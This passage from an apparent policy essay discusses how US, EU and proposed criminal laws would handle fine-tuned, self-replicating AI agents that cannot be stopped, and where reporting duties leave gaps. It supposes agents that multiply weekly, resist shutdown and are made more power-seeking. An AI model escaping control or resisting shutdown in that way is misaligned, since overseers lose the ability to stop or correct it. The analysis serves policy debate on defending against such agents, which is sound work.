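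New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. A 72-hour deadline suits an emergency better than a 15-day one, because an agent that doubles every week would more than quadruple in 15 days.

Both laws apply to companies that build leading models. SB 53 covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train one. The fine-tuning job priced in the previous section, for a model with 70 billion weights, would use about one 24-millionth of that, so someone who altered a downloaded model for misuse would not have to report it to California. The original developer might have to if it found out. The cloud company most likely to discover the agent does not have to report it under either law unless it also develops leading models.

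The European Union's rules could reach further in principle. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its legal provider if the change significantly alters its capabilities or systemic risk. A group planning a crime will not comply with a provider's obligations, but a company that openly sold a more power-seeking version of a model might have to.

Fishman proposes using criminal law against the people who alter models. He wants the US Congress to state that deliberately fine-tuning a model to facilitate violence is evidence of premeditation, and that doing so for a designated foreign terrorist organisation is material support for terrorism. His proposal would not increase the liability of the original models' developers.

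The two proposals would apply at different times. Premeditation increases the sentence once prosecutors have a violent crime to charge, so it would do little to prevent one. Prosecutors could charge a technician who trains a model for Islamic State with material support before anyone uses the model. Under either proposal, they would have to prove the purpose of the training, which may be difficult when the training examples look like office work.

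Neither proposal would cover someone who frees an AI because they believe it deserves freedom, or a developer who releases a self-supporting agent to see what happens, since these people don't intend violence. A law that covered them would have to ban the release of any agent deliberately made impossible to stop, whatever its makers hoped it would do. It would also need an exception for researchers who train models to misbehave in sealed tests, because defences against such agents depend on their work.
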